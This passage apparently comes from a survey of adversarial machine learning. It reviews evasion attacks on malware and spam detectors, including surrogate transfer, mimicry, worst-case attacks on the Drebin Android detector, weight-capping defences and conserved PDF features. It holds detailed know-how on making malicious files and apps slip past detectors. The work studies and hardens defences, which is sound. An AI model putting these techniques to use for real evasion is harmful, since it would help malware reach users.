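| Neural network | Seemed much more robust than the SVMs | Missed far more, with perfect or limited knowledge |

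The density term slowed the attack on the linear SVM because the best direction of attack is the same everywhere, so any pull towards legitimate files diverts some of the allowance to less useful keywords. The ban on removing keywords also limited imitation, since a malicious file can't come to resemble a legitimate one that has fewer of some keyword.

Attacks computed on a surrogate worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge, at least without the density term. But the surrogates' 100 files came from the same test set as the files under attack, so they represented the detector's data unusually well. Surrogates in real attacks may lack this advantage.

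### Why imitation seemed to beat full knowledge

Against the neural network, an attacker who used full knowledge only to lower g did worse than one who also used imitation. An exact worst-case attack cannot do worse than imitation at the same limit, so the search must have failed to find the lowest score.

A hypothetical detector with one feature makes this concrete. Its score is

g(x) = exp(−x²) − 2 exp(−(x − 6)²) + 0.5

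The first term is a hill around a malicious training example at 0, and the second is a hollow around a legitimate one at 6. A malicious item starts at x = 1, with a score of 0.87, and the attacker may move it by up to 5. Gradient descent moves it right in steps of 0.1 until a step lowers the score by less than 0.001. It stops at about x = 2.6, where the score is 0.50 and the item is still labelled malicious.

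A second search adds a density term for the legitimate example, with λ = 1 and h = 3. The term is wide enough to pull the item across the flat stretch, so the search continues to x = 6, where the score is −1.5. In both searches, the attacker had the same limit and complete knowledge of g. An attacker who calculated g at many points between −4 and 6 would also have found the hollow, without imitating anything.

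The failure therefore lies in the search, and other changes to the objective can also fix it. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, attacked RBF-kernel SVMs that sorted handwritten digits into ten classes. Gradient descent on the top class's score succeeded on about 24% of images within 30 steps. Lowering the ratio of that score to the runner-up's succeeded on every image and changed the images by about the same amount on average. The attacker had full knowledge in both cases. The ratio does not help against a two-class detector, because one class's score is the negative of the other's and the ratio never changes.

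Such failures can mislead a designer who is choosing between detectors. In the same study, gradient descent got 42% of spam past an SVM with γ = 0.2 but only 13% past one with γ = 100, although the two were about equally accurate. Han and Rubinstein suggest choosing γ to resist gradient descent. But on the digits, their ratio attack succeeded every time at every γ they tried, so this protection may fail if the attacker changes method. They also use "mimicry attack" differently, to mean an attack that aims at one particular wrong class.

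Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the test with unlimited changes, described earlier, into a routine check for this kind of failure. They recommend changing the objective if the attack still fails, though they admit that finding a better one is hard to automate.

The remedy for a worst-case test is to run several searches, including one with a density term, and keep the lowest g(x′) found for each item. The result is still a worst-case estimate, because the density term is used only to help find the minimum.

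### When attacks on a surrogate transfer

An attack transfers if an item altered to evade a surrogate also evades the real classifier. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an estimate of how well this works. Suppose the attacker moves an item a Euclidean distance of d_max in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. If the real score is roughly linear over that distance, it falls by about

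d_max × ‖∇g(x)‖ × cos θ

where ‖∇g(x)‖ is the steepness of the real score and θ is the angle between the gradients of the two classifiers. With perfect knowledge, the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the worst-case damage that survives the transfer.

The earlier toy filter is an example if its features can take any value. The frequency rule acts as the surrogate, and the cosine between its frequency differences and the filter's real weights is 0.55. If changes are limited to a Euclidean distance of 1, an attacker could lower the score by 3.75 using the real weights, or by about 2.1 using the frequency differences.

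In the formula, transfer depends on how steep the target's score is and how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's score would change if the attacker trained the surrogate on a different sample. If the score would change a lot, the attack may exploit a dip that exists only in that surrogate.

The experiments used images of handwritten 8s and 9s. The target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker did not query the target. Each learning method was used to train a complex model and a simpler one, mostly by varying regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Attacks on the simpler surrogates generally transferred better. They worked about as well when the surrogate was trained on a fifth as many images.

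A test on Android apps confirmed the main findings. The attacker could add up to 30 yes/no features to each malicious app, and the detectors wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

Transfer also depended on the kind of change an attack made. Attacks crafted against other models transferred well to random forests on the digits but much less well on the apps. The digit attacks altered almost every pixel slightly, and even a tiny difference can change a decision tree's output. One tree tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The app attacks changed only a few features, so many of the trees were unaffected.

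Attacks on a surrogate sometimes do more damage than attacks on the target itself. Demontis and colleagues saw this in their poisoning experiments and cite earlier reports of it for evasion. It happens because a smoother surrogate, like the density term, can guide the search past poor local minima in the target's score.

The attack on PDFRATE shows that an attack can transfer well from a poor surrogate. PDFRATE's random forest has no usable gradient, so even an attacker with a complete copy would need a surrogate to run a gradient attack. Šrndić and Laskov used an SVM and the 2013 objective with its density term. When the attacker lacked PDFRATE's training data, the SVM classified only 61% of that data correctly and labeled more than a quarter of the malicious files benign before any attack. The attack still worked better than mimicry and cut the median score on PDFRATE to about a third.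 With PDFRATE's training data, it cut the median to 29%.

The attack moved every file far past the SVM's threshold, yet about a third of PDFRATE's trees still typically voted "malicious". Evading a surrogate by a wide margin is useful because it leaves room for such disagreement between the surrogate and the target.

### What recent work has changed

Later research supports the preference for simple surrogates. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted how strongly two versions of CLIP, a large image model, were biased towards simple patterns. For both versions, the surrogate with the strongest bias produced the attacks that transferred best. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that attacks on malware detectors transferred better after a single gradient step than after many, because the repeated steps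 had fitted the changes too closely to the surrogate. An attacker therefore gains from a wide margin, but optimising too precisely against the surrogate can make attacks transfer less well.

Researchers have also asked whether a surrogate should itself be robust. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that image classifiers trained to resist attack make better surrogates when the target is unknown, since they rely on more general features of the image. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and found that a surrogate's rank made no significant difference to how well attacks transferred. These results are compatible because the first study compares defended models with ordinary ones, while the second compares defended models with each other. An attacker unsure which surrogate to use can also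 combine several kinds, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for doing so.

A bigger change is to transfer a learned policy for altering apps instead of the finished apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy on a surrogate detector to choose each change to a malicious Android app and decide when to submit the app. They then used the policy against other detectors, which revealed only whether they labelled an app malicious. Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, transferring the policy gave a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than transferring finished apps. The policy can keep altering an app after a failed submission, so its advantage may be smaller for an attacker who gets only one try.

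McFadden and colleagues also gave every attack in their main comparison the same set of possible changes and the same access to the target. Earlier studies had often introduced a new strategy together with new kinds of change, so it was hard to tell which had caused the improvement.

Attackers may not need to train a surrogate if the developer publishes part of the system. Gmail uses an openly released model to decide which specialised malware detector should examine each file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind fooled this model in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Against a strengthened version, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Perfect knowledge is therefore a realistic assumption for the published part of such a system, even if the detectors behind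 it remain secret.

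## Both attacks on one Android malware detector, and the defence of even weights

The clearest way to compare worst-case and mimicry attacks is to run both on the same classifier with the same limit on changes. Demontis and colleagues did this in 2017 with Drebin, a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps and can run on the phone. They also trained a version in which no single feature could have a large weight, and tested whether it was harder to evade.

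### The detector, the data and the attackers

Drebin inspects an app without running it and records which of a long list of text strings the app contains. Each string is a yes/no feature. Four groups of features come from the app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests, such as permission to send text messages. Four more come from the app's code and include the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. A linear SVM then computes the score.

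The data set contained 121,329 legitimate apps and 5,615 malicious ones. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it, and as legitimate if none did. In each of 10 runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random. They trained the detector on half of these and gave the other half to the attackers who needed examples. The remaining 67,000 or so apps formed the test set.

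Drebin finds more than a million features in these apps. Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 whose frequencies in malicious and legitimate apps differed most, about 7,000 of them from the code. Dropping the rest hardly affected ordinary accuracy, but it may have helped the mimicry attacker, who ranks features by the same difference. Many of the dropped features were rare ones whose importance this attacker would underrate, like "thesis" in the toy spam filter. A detector that used all the features might show a wider gap between the two attacks.

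Three attackers used the greedy algorithm, each with a different ranking of the features:

- The attacker with perfect knowledge used the detector's real weights.
- The attacker with limited knowledge used the weights of a surrogate SVM trained on the second set of 30,000 apps.
- The mimicry attacker used the frequency rule on that same set.

In one setting the attackers could only add features, and in the other they could also remove features from the code. They could never remove features from the manifest, because an app that loses a permission may stop working. A fourth attacker knew nothing about Drebin and ran malicious apps through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises code. To test this attack, Demontis and colleagues took about 1,500 malicious apps from other collections and disguised each in seven ways.

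### What each attack achieved

The study compared four detectors, all with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate apps:

| Detector | Training | Largest weight | Detection rate without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | As in Drebin | About 2.5 | Slightly below the ensemble's |
| Ensemble | Average of 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the training apps and half the features | About 1 | More than 96% |
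| Secured SVM | Cap on every weight | 0.5 | Slightly below the ensemble's |
| Secured SVM, manifest only | Cap on every weight, no features from the code | 0.5 | Much lower |

Under the attack with perfect knowledge, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes per app, while the secured SVM's rate took fifteen changes to fall that far. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio is 7.5. Both results are true worst cases for the permitted changes, because both detectors are linear.

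Mimicry did less damage for the same number of changes, although the attacker could make the same kinds of change.

Disguising the code without any particular target had little effect. Every detector still caught at least 90% of the malicious apps, even when DexGuard encrypted most of their code. Two well-chosen changes reduced the standard SVM's detection rate far more than this extensive but untargeted disguising did, although the two tests used different malicious apps.

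The attack on the standard SVM most often added a call to a function that reads the text of an SMS message. Only 2.4% of malicious apps contained this call. It carried 0.25% of the total absolute weight, 25 times the share it would have had if all 10,000 features were weighted equally. The attack on the secured SVM most often removed a call that looks up the phone's network operator. This call appeared in 46% of malicious apps and carried only 0.04% of the total absolute weight.

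The attacker of the secured SVM relied on removing features because tuning had allowed larger positive weights than negative ones. Adding a feature typical of legitimate apps therefore achieved little. This helps the defender because removing something from a working app is usually harder than adding something.

Fifteen features out of 10,000 is still a small change, and Demontis and colleagues concede that the secured SVM may not be robust enough against attackers who know its weights or can estimate them. They suggest retraining often and varying how the training data are collected so that attackers learn less about the system, which would make the defence depend partly on secrecy.

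### Why capping the weights forces more changes

Let M be the largest absolute weight in a linear classifier. An attacker who changes K yes/no features can lower the score by at most the sum of the K heaviest weights, and none of those is larger than M:

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ |w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K × M

Here w₍₁₎ is the heaviest weight, w₍₂₎ the next heaviest, and so on. Dividing by K shows that each change lowers the score by at most M on average. An attacker must therefore change more than s / M features to bring a malicious item with a score of s below zero. If the designer can halve M without lowering s, this minimum doubles.

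The condition about s matters because dividing all the weights and the bias by ten makes M ten times smaller but evasion no harder, since every score shrinks by the same factor. Trimming the weights of a trained classifier can fail for the same reason. If we cap every weight in the toy spam filter at 1 in absolute value, the email with "prize", "free" and "click" scores 1.5 instead of 3.0, and two changes still get it through.

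Demontis and colleagues instead impose the cap during training. Their secured SVM solves

minimise ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)) subject to a ≤ wₖ ≤ b for every feature k

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a legitimate one, and C sets how much errors count. Only the limits a and b are new. The second sum penalises any malicious app that scores below 1 and any legitimate app that scores above −1, so the classifier cannot satisfy the cap by shrinking all its scores. It has to make up the lost score from other features.

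Two hypothetical spam filters show the effect. A spam email contains ten suspicious words, and both filters have a bias of −3. Filter A gives two of the words a weight of 2 and the other eight a weight of 0.25. Filter B gives all ten a weight of 0.6. Both give the email a score of 3, and the spammer may only remove words:

| Words removed | Lowest score, filter A | Lowest score, filter B |
|---|---|---|
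| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −1.75 | 0.0 |
| 6 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

The spammer must remove two words to evade filter A and six to evade filter B. But filter B can miss spam that filter A catches. If another spam email contains only the two words that filter A weights heavily, filter A scores it 1 and blocks it, while filter B scores it −1.8 and lets it through. Even weights work well only when malicious items usually show many signs at once. They also require the classifier to store and check many features, so Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity, meaning reliance on few features.

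They chose the limits by trying nine combinations and simulating worst-case attacks on held-out training data. Each combination's score was its ordinary detection rate plus one hundredth of its average detection rate under attack. Because security had so little weight, the winning combination's ordinary detection rate could be at most one percentage point below that of any other. The gain in robustness therefore came with little loss of ordinary detection, at least on this data.

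### Where the idea came from

Globerson and Roweis had already warned against giving any single feature too much weight in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006). They considered the usual methods of spreading weight too generic and proposed a training method based on game theory instead. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (2009), Kolcz and Teo applied the idea of even weights to attacks on linear classifiers. They observed that a spammer can often guess which words are most informative, so a filter that relies heavily on those words is easy to beat. One of their methods averaged several classifiers trained on random subsets of the features, much like the ensembles that Biggio and colleagues tested in 2010.

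These earlier methods were based on intuition and experiment. Demontis and colleagues derived their method from the bound on the fall in score. Their secured SVM had more even weights than the ensemble and resisted attack better.

The earlier bounds for different units of change show that the right defence depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. A cap on the largest weight is suited to defending against an attacker who is limited in the number of changes or in their total size. An ordinary SVM already suits a Euclidean limit, because it keeps the sum of the squared weights small. Against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, the designer should penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to concentrate the weight in a few features, whereas the cap spreads it out. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, likewise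 conclude that the penalty on the weights should match the kind of evasion attack.

Evenness by itself is a poor guide to security. A common measure of it is

E = (2 / (n − 1)) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

where n is the number of features and F(k) is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k heaviest. E is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 0 when a single feature has all the weight. Filter B scores 1 on this measure, and filter A about 0.48.

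Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers, each on a different sample of 200 items, and compared each classifier's E with the average number of changes needed to evade it. The correlation was almost zero. They suggest this is because E does not account for the data. For example, a filter with perfectly even weights is still easy to evade if most spam scores just above its threshold.

This is consistent with the Drebin result. Demontis and colleagues deliberately changed how the weights were distributed and used simulated attacks to choose the cap, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked at differences that arose by chance between small training samples. But it means a designer can't skip the simulated attacks and just pick the classifier with the most even weights.

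### Why the defence does less against mimicry

If all the weights have the same size, knowing their order doesn't help, so an attacker can do as well as the worst-case attacker by knowing only which features raise the score and which lower it.

Suppose a spammer removes the ten suspicious words in random order. Evading filter A takes 5.8 removals on average, because the spammer often wastes several on unimportant words, while evading filter B always takes six. Even weights therefore triple the number of removals for a spammer who knows filter A's weights but barely change it for one who is guessing.

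The mimicry attacker, who has a rough idea of the weights, falls between the two. In the Drebin tests, the secured SVM's advantage was clearest against the attackers with perfect and limited knowledge. A designer who expects only mimicry attacks has less to gain from capping the weights, and may even lose by it. In the 2010 ensemble study, SpamAssassin's more even weights did worse than learned ones against an attacker who chose changes at random.

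Once altered malicious apps have the same feature vectors as legitimate ones, no choice of weights can tell them apart. This is the extreme case of the total variation limit described earlier.

Demontis and colleagues found that mimicry moved malicious apps in this direction. After many changes, the altered apps looked very much like legitimate ones, even though the attacker had removed nothing from the manifest. The perfect-knowledge attack produced apps that looked less like legitimate ones. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the features, and that no learning method could then separate the two classes well.

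Their evidence for this is suggestive but coarse. They compared the share of features present in each of the eight groups, averaged over many apps. Matching averages do not prove that the feature vectors coincide, because two sets of apps can match on all eight averages and still differ in which features occur together. A non-linear detector might pick up that difference.

The detector that used only the manifest was meant to limit imitation. If an attacker can't remove features, a malicious app keeps all its suspicious ones. But this detector missed many more malicious apps even without an attack, so the features that are hardest to change were not informative enough on their own.

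### Fewer features can mean easier evasion

Capping the weights spreads the evidence over many features. Feature selection, which designers routinely use to save computation and avoid overfitting, concentrates the evidence in a few. Designers often check only that discarding features doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered items.

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) tested what this does under attack. They trained spam filters on emails from the Enron corpus, using between 5 and 1,000 words. Like Demontis and colleagues, they kept the words whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. The simulated spammer queried the filter to find a small change that would evade it, and sent the original email if the change was too large.

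Without an attack, the error rate typically stopped improving after a certain number of words, but the best number tended to be higher under attack. This was true of naive Bayes, SVMs with linear and RBF kernels, and neural networks. When much of the email was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors.

A classifier is easier to evade when an attacker can substitute one feature for another. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or replace the letter "o" with a zero, without spoiling the message. If the designer has kept "money" as a feature and discarded "cash", the swap removes a suspicious word and adds none that the filter checks. Counting each changed word in full overstates the spammer's effort, because a synonym serves the same purpose. Li and Vorobeychik found that evasion took much less effort when they allowed for such substitutions, and less still as the number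 of possible substitutes grew.

Their simplest remedy is to merge interchangeable words into one feature, which is 1 if the email contains any of them. Swapping one for another then leaves the feature unchanged. This significantly improved robustness, but it only works for substitutes the designer has thought of.

Li and Vorobeychik also propose training a linear classifier against simulated attackers. The method groups the malicious training emails into 100 clusters, treats each cluster as one attacker, and computes how each would respond to the current classifier. It then retrains the classifier against those responses and repeats the process. The training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours using few features, but a classifier that relies on too few does badly against the simulated attacks. They report that this method significantly outperformed earlier ones.

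Zhang and colleagues account for attacks when selecting features. Their method either starts with no features and adds one at a time, or starts with all of them and removes one at a time. At each step, it trains a classifier for every possible choice, measures its accuracy, and simulates attacks to find how many changes it takes to evade the classifier. It then makes the choice with the best combination of accuracy and resistance to evasion. This is slow, because choosing 100 words out of 500 by adding one at a time means training a classifier and simulating attacks for each of about 45,000 sets of words.

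The method's advantage on spam held at every size tested from 100 to 400 words, whether or not the attacker knew the filter's weights. But the method only postponed evasion. An attacker who knew the selected words and trained a surrogate on just 500 emails could still get almost any spam through by changing up to 20 words.

The results on PDF malware varied more between runs. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge, but most were when the attacker had to use a surrogate. Because the attacker could only add keywords, the method mainly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files, which makes benign files harder to imitate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a quick rule for choosing features without simulating attacks.

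These studies also cast some doubt on the first step of the Drebin experiment, which cut a million features to 10,000. Ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same, but that does not show that robustness did too. A version with more features might have withstood more changes, especially with a cap on its weights.

### Linear defences in recent tests

In 2025 the secured SVM competed against newer designs at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the contest and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. The other entries included the original Drebin and SVM-CB, another linear detector with limits on its weights. Its designers were concerned with the natural evolution of malware, so they limited the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time.

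The detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. They had to keep false positives to 1% or less. In the main test of evasion, the attacker knew the features, saw the detector's scores and could make unlimited queries. The attacker could change 25, 50 or 100 features per app.

DeepTrust runs two neural networks in a fixed sequence, and the first to meet a set condition classifies the app. Its designers trained both networks on altered malicious apps, one much more heavily than the other. In a test on altered feature vectors, DeepTrust's detection rate at one attack strength was 266% higher than the next-best competitor's. Because a detection rate can't exceed 100%, the competitor's was at most about 27%. In a separate test on altered apps, DeepTrust's lead was up to 217%.

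The linear detectors clearly lost, but the contest did not test them against attacks with few changes, where the cap had helped most. Its weakest attack allowed 25 changes, and the secured SVM's detection rate in the 2017 study had already fallen to 60% after 15. The contest also used newer apps for testing than for training, which makes detection harder even without an attack.

DeepTrust's own robustness is harder to judge. The contest measured only what a search through repeated queries could find, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues designed the sequence of networks to frustrate that kind of search. An attacker who knew both networks could look for changes that fool both. The contest shows that DeepTrust resisted this attack much better than its rivals, but its worst-case detection rate could be considerably lower than the rate the contest measured.

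Attacks have improved too. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) evaded four Android detectors that use different kinds of features. They needed few queries and checked that the modified apps still worked. They also accounted for how one edit to an app can change several features at once. Such edits weaken the guarantee that a cap provides, because the cap limits the effect of each feature and not of each edit. With a cap of 0.5, an edit that changes three features could lower the score by as much as 1.5.

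## Changes to features and changes to real files

Most of the attacks described so far change a feature vector directly. A real attacker has to change an email, app or file, and the classifier then computes features from the result. A change to the features is realisable only if some working email, app or file has the altered features.

### Why a feature vector may match no working object

Some features depend on others. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Validating Models of Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning*, give the example of a PDF detector that records a file's size and the number of objects in it. An attack on the feature vector can raise the object count without changing the size, but adding objects to a real file makes it larger. Network traffic has many such dependencies. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based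 IDS* (2025) points out that times, byte counts and packet counts often change together, that many values have a fixed meaning in the protocol, and that altering traffic can cause delays that a detector may notice.

Removing content can stop an object from working. Deleting one part of a malicious PDF may change a single feature and disable the attack, whereas adding parts of a legitimate file usually leaves the attack intact.

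One edit can also change several features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the unplanned changes side-effect features. They arise because an added part often needs supporting parts to fit into the object. If δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects, the classifier receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Side effects can raise the score as easily as lower it, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

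An attacker usually can't compute the best feature vector and convert it back into a file, because many vectors don't correspond to any file and a single vector can correspond to many. Digital images are easier to attack this way because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

### The effect on each threat model

An exact worst-case test that allows impossible changes still gives a valid bound, though a loose one, if the feature vectors it allows include all those an attacker can reach with working objects. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of this, that an attack on a real object exists only if an attack on its features exists. The converse also requires that the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with a valid edit, which is rarely possible in software.

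Suppose the toy spam advertises a prize draw, so it has to keep the word "prize". With two changes, the unrestricted worst-case attack inserts "thesis" and removes "prize", which gives a score of −1.5. A spammer who keeps "prize" does best by inserting "thesis" and removing "free", which gives −1.0. Both versions get through at a threshold of zero, but a threshold of −1 would stop the realisable version, which keeps "prize".

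The bound can fail if A leaves out part of R, so a feature-based test can also understate the damage. For example, a limit of 50 changed features excludes an edit that changes 60, even if the attacker could make it in a few seconds.

Mimicry by merging avoids some of these problems because it starts from real objects. Imitating one feature at a time can produce a combination that no working object has, but the words in a genuine email already occur together, and a page from a genuine PDF already has its supporting parts. The malicious part must still stay, along with any features that record it. In the toy example, a spammer who follows the frequency rule but keeps "prize" still needs five changes, and the score falls to −0.8 instead of −1.8.

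### Conditions for an attack on a real object

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that the designer of such an attack should specify:

- Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. An attacker may, for example, be able to add content but not remove it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the evaluator has to choose a set of tests that both versions must pass.
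- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This often needs human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive any cleaning the system does before classification. A spam filter that discarded invisible text, for instance, would undo an attack that hid good words there.

These conditions are usually stricter than limits on feature values. Some of them, such as keeping a program close to the usual size, may not correspond to any feature.

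Scano and colleagues accept the first two conditions but dispute the others. They argue that unused code is hard to identify automatically, and that no machine learning malware detector so far includes the cleaning steps that earlier papers called trivial. They also see no general need for an altered app to look plausible. This is reasonable for malware that only an automated detector examines, but a spam email has to persuade its reader. The threat model should therefore specify which conditions apply and why.

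### Conserved features in malicious PDFs

Tong and colleagues tested whether attacks on feature vectors can adequately replace attacks on real files when training a detector. They considered feature-vector attacks adequate if a detector trained against them also resisted attacks using real files, even if some of the altered vectors matched no file.

Tong and colleagues used four PDF detectors, all SVMs. SL2013 and its successor Hidost record which parts occur in a file's internal structure. The other two use PDFRATE's 135 documented features, one as numbers and the other as yes/no values. Tong and colleagues hardened each detector by repeatedly attacking it, adding the successful attacks to its training data and retraining it.

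They did this with two kinds of attack. EvadeML edits actual PDF files, guided by the detector's scores, and uses an isolated test machine to check that they are still malicious. The other attack changes feature vectors freely to minimise

g(x′) + λ Σ (x′ₖ − xₖ)²

where λ sets the price of change. This attack has no fixed limit, so its strength depends on λ: the lower the price, the more it changes.

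Finally, they ran EvadeML against each detector with 100 malicious files that they had kept out of training. The table shows the share of files for which it failed to find an evading version:

| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened on feature vectors | Hardened on feature vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
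| PDFRATE, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not tested |
| PDFRATE, yes/no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on free feature changes helped SL2013 and Hidost a great deal, but they still fell well short of the detectors trained on real files. Tong and colleagues attribute the gap to "conserved" features, meaning those where changing one alone would destroy the malicious function. Some conserved features record the script that carries out the attack. Others, such as the one for the file's pages, are common in legitimate files too, but the PDF may break without them.

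To find conserved features, Tong and colleagues removed or replaced each part of known malicious files and checked whether the files still behaved maliciously. They found eight among SL2013's 6,087 features, seven among Hidost's 961 and four in the yes/no version of PDFRATE. Numerical features have no clear equivalent, since an attacker can usually change a count slightly.

Preventing the feature-space attack from changing these few features closed most of the gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. Tong and colleagues then retrained SL2013 on additional feature vectors that combined malicious and legitimate files, which raised the figure from 87% to 94%. Holding the conserved features constant also improved performance on unaltered files. Retraining with the unrestricted attack had probably trained the detectors to recognise malicious files that lacked the parts that make them work, which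 no real attacker could use.

Ordinary feature selection does not reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard penalty on the weights to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of them were conserved. They had to select 510 features before all eight conserved features were included. A feature can separate the classes well because malware authors are careless, for example when they leave the author's name blank, and they can easily change such a feature.

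Tong and colleagues measured robustness by counting evasions at a threshold of zero for every detector, instead of setting each to the same false positive rate, so part of the gain from hardening could come from detectors flagging more files of every kind. This matters most for the numerical version of PDFRATE, which withstood every EvadeML attack after feature-space training but caught noticeably fewer unaltered malicious files at low false positive rates.

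### Mimicry that uses the detector's scores

Tong and colleagues also adapted the mimicry attack that Šrndić and Laskov had used on PDFRATE. The attack makes 30 versions of each malicious file, and Tong and colleagues chose the best one using the target detector's scores instead of those of the attacker's own classifier. A stronger variant, Mimicry+, starts from the 30 legitimate files that the target detector scores as most legitimate, instead of choosing them at random. It also checks that all the merged versions still work before choosing among them, so that it doesn't pick a broken file over a working one.

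Mimicry+ is not mimicry if the term means imitating legitimate items without knowing g. It uses the target's scores both to choose what to imitate and to choose the best result. The ordinary version uses the scores only to choose the best result, but even that is a large advantage. If each merged file had an independent 5% chance of evading the detector, at least one of 30 would succeed 79% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because all 30 files contain the same malicious part.

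Mimicry+ is not a worst-case attack either. It considers only merged files, and a legitimate file's own score doesn't reliably predict the score after merging. In the toy filter, a legitimate email with "invoice", "meeting" and "regards" scores −2.8, and one with "thesis" and "free" scores −2.0. Mimicry+ would rank the first higher, but merging it with the spam gives a score of 1.2, while merging the second gives 0.5, because the spam already contains "free". Since Mimicry+ uses the detector's scores to rank files, it represents an imitator who can see those scores, and its success rate may be too high for an attacker who can't.

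The 2019 version of the study, *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* by Tong, Li and colleagues, reports the results of these attacks. The table again shows the share of attacks that failed. In reverse mimicry, the attacker knows nothing about the detector and puts malicious content into a legitimate file.

| Attack | Detector | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened on feature vectors | Hardened on feature vectors, conserved features fixed |
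|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRATE, numerical | 6% | 100% | Not tested |
| Mimicry+ | PDFRATE, yes/no | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFRATE, numerical | 32% | 100% | Not tested |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFRATE, yes/no | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | Structure-based | 28% | 47% | 97% |

A detector trained on real files altered in one way could thus fail badly against real files altered in another. After training on EvadeML's output, the numerical version of PDFRATE stopped EvadeML on 96% of files but Mimicry+ on only 6%, even though EvadeML can insert, delete and swap content and Mimicry+ only adds it. The "vaccinated" PDFRATE had failed in a similar way. Training on feature vectors protected against a wider range of attacks, probably because it did not depend on one program's way of editing files.

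Conserved features are not a complete safeguard. Another attack by Tong and colleagues exploited a bug in PDFRATE's feature extractor, so that conserved features still present in the file were missing from the detector's input. The detectors hardened on feature vectors withstood this attack as well, but the numerical version hardened with EvadeML stopped it only 30% of the time.

### Measuring strength by edits to the object

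For files and apps, as for emails, attack strength should measure the attacker's edits or the amount of content added. The parts of a PDF form a tree, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines attack strength as the number of main branches in which the attacker may insert or delete content. In the paper's data, a file can have 42 such branches. The branch that holds the pages accounts for 1,195 of the detector's yes/no features, so an attack strength of one allows up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ feature vectors from that branch alone.

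Chen and colleagues trained a neural network whose score they could bound by formal methods over all the permitted changes. They proved that, on average over three limits of this kind, the network would detect at least 92.27% of the malicious test files, whichever of these changes the attacker made. The network wrongly flagged 0.56% of legitimate files, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary PDF detectors.

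They then ran attacks that did not have to respect the limits. The table compares the effort needed to evade the hardened network with the effort needed to evade other detectors:

| Attack | Increase in changed features | Increase in edits to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Improved version of EvadeML | Up to 3.6 times | Up to 21 times |
| Version adapted to the defence | Up to 10 times | Up to 3.7 times |

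Counting features makes the defence look better against the adapted attack, and counting edits makes it look better against the other one.

Pierazzi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Android apps. The secured SVM forced an attacker to change more features than the standard SVM did, but the altered apps differed little in size and other overall statistics. They concluded that counting changed features overestimates how much the defence adds to the attacker's work.

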